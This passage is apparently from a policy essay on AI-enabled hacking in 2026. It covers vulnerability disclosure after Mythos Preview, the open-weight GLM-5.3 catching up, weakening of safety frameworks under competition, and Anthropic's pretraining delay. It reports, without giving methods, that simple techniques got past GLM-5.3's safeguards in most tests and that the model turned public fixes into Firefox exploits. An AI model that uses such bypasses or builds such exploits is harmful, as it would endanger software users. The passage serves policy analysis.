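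The number of patches was bound to rise, since many of the reports were recent and some fixes are released without an announcement. But the reporting was slow. Even if Anthropic had sent all 530 reports in the 45 days after its announcement, reporting 3,900 at that rate would have taken about 11 months.

Too few people were available to check and fix flaws, so their speed would have limited the benefit of extra months of restricted access. Paying for more maintainers might have helped as much as a longer lead. Companies that fix their own code are faster. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on sale, although that figure includes flaws of any severity.

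### When other models caught up

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a rival closed model, caught up almost immediately. In April, it made a large jump on AISI's hacking tests, as Mythos Preview did. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before they can use its most capable models for hacking, so its progress didn't give everyone the capability. But some criminals were already using frontier models. In May, Google confirmed the first known case of a criminal carrying out a real attack using a previously unknown flaw that an AI system had found.

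Open-weight models took longer. On 4 June, Andrew Strait of AISI warned that they might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, 2026). Later that month, the security firm Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights after a two-week delay, about 143 days after Mythos Preview was announced.

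Maintainers who needed the full 90 days to deal with a flaw had to hear about it by 30 May to finish before that release. A week earlier, Anthropic had reported only 530 of the estimated 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software.

Anthropic researchers concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques did not work against Claude models with safeguards.

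It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 fully matched Mythos Preview. According to Zhipu's figures, it beat even Fable 5 at finding known flaws but trailed it at writing exploits. On Epoch AI's cyber index, it lagged closed models by six to seven months. Counting back from August, that puts it level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in stressing the danger of models with weak safeguards.

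Whether a model can carry out real attacks matters more to defenders than whether it equals a particular rival. GLM-5.3 could carry them out, as its Firefox exploits in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) show. The attacks worked on every version current between 17 September and 26 October, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German trade report. Mozilla fixed the vulnerability on 27 October, after Epoch AI had notified it. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report.

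Mozilla had benefited from Mythos Preview as much as almost anyone, but five months later an open-weight model could still break into its browser. Part of the problem was that Mozilla published fixes before users received them, so attackers could study them first. Delivering fixes sooner after publishing them would solve that problem, but early access to a better model doesn't.

### When a rival has no safeguards

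Large developers have written safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take before training or releasing dangerous models. Some of these frameworks allow weaker precautions if competitors don't take any. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

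Google DeepMind's framework says the company might follow its own protocols only if others in the field adopt similar ones. Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and any promise in it to delay development depends largely on whether Anthropic has a significant lead.

These clauses exist for a sensible reason. If anyone can download a model that helps with hacking, a strict filter on a similar closed model inconveniences honest customers and stops few attackers. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. A developer also has less reason to spend two months building a filter if it expects an equivalent model without safeguards to be available within five months.

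The company that would benefit from looser rules also decides whether the rival's model is equivalent, and it can choose the measure that suits it. With GLM-5.3, a company that wanted to relax its safeguards could cite the model's result at finding known flaws, while one that wanted to keep them could cite Epoch AI's index. Letting an outside body such as AISI make the comparison would reduce this problem.

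Developers' public behaviour in 2026 shows little sign of a race to the bottom on safety. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic was pausing model launches as a voluntary safety measure months after GLM-5.3 came out. Zhipu itself delayed the release of GLM-5.3, though only by two weeks. The pressure to release quickly may be stronger on companies with less money or fewer loyal customers.

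### Slowing down to gain time

A leading developer can also try to gain time by slowing its own progress. Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Developers would use the time to improve alignment, which means getting models to act as their makers intend. Amodei thinks such a delay would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the relevant failures.

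Competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and policy tools for a joint slowdown.

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the company's weights. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment and related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

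The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to have very little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the new model starts training later but presumably with better methods.

Both numbers can be right, because Anthropic's security staff get six more weeks before there is a new model to steal, while people preparing for the next dangerous capability get only two or three more days. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic was between training runs and would have spent those weeks on other stages anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell, but the independent evaluators now working inside the company might be able to.

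Other measures slow research itself. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes barring companies from spending more than 15% of their computing power on such research.

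| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

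The two figures for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, are from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They explain that a waiting period has a limited effect because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even over six generations of models, such waits would total only 12 weeks.

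All the estimates in the table come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model, so they aren't independent. They also depend on how much AI will speed up AI research, which is very uncertain. Still, on these figures, only the cap would gain at least one year, the low end of Amodei's "year or two".

### The lead during a slowdown

A slowdown could also let competitors catch up. Amodei rejects stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a third writer agrees with Amodei on the narrower point that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to hold China back.

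In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers' progress depends partly on their own chips, staff and data. The rest depends on the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models in research. Some of these sources would help less if American companies slowed down, so measured lags alone don't show how much time developers have to put safeguards in place.

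A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the follower normally advances as fast as the leader, that a share h of its progress is homegrown, and that the rest rises and falls with the leader's speed. If the leader slows to a fraction s of its normal speed for T months, the leader advances by sT and the follower by hT + (1 − h)sT. The lag, measured in months of normal progress, therefore shrinks by

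h(1 − s)T.

For a follower who starts six months behind, the results after a year are:

| Homegrown share of progress | Leader at half speed | Leader stops completely |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.5 months behind | 3 months behind |
| 50% | 3 months behind | Level |
| 100% | Level | 6 months ahead |

With a homegrown share of 50%, a leader six months ahead could stop for a year before the follower caught up, twice the length of its lead. Defenders would also gain time, because the follower would take 12 months to reach the leader's current level instead of six. If the leader slowed to half speed rather than stopping, the follower would take eight months.

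Nobody has measured the homegrown share, and the model simplifies how copying works. A follower can keep distilling models the leader has already released, so its progress wouldn't slow immediately. Effective defences against distillation would slow it sooner. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it plausibly contributes a lot to Chinese models and is comparatively easy to restrict.

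Published training methods are not on their list of American help. Public races would continue during a slowdown unless their organisers also stopped, so a follower would keep gaining from the results as it would from its own research. The leader can normally use a new method too, but if it has stopped training, only the follower benefits.

Suppose the races produced one method a year that worked at full scale and saved as much compute as Muon. By the earlier estimate for Muon, that method would bring a follower about half a month to a month and a half closer to a leader that stopped training for a year. With a homegrown share of 50%, the follower would gain six months in all, so the races would account for at most about a quarter of its gain. The true share is probably smaller, because followers would find some of the methods without the races. The leader could also adopt the method as soon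 as it resumed training, though the follower would keep any models it had already built.

Under a cap on research compute, public races would give the leading developer a loophole. Volunteers would test training methods on computers that the cap doesn't cover, and the developer could use the results in the models it was still allowed to train. The speedrun is too small for this to matter much today, but the loophole would grow if AI agents ran thousands of experiments in larger races.

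The races make almost no difference under Anthropic's actual delay, because the company is still doing research and can use any new method when pretraining starts in January. They would matter most if only the leaders stopped completely. Race organisers would then have the strongest reason to delay publishing an unusually large gain, since only the followers could use it immediately.
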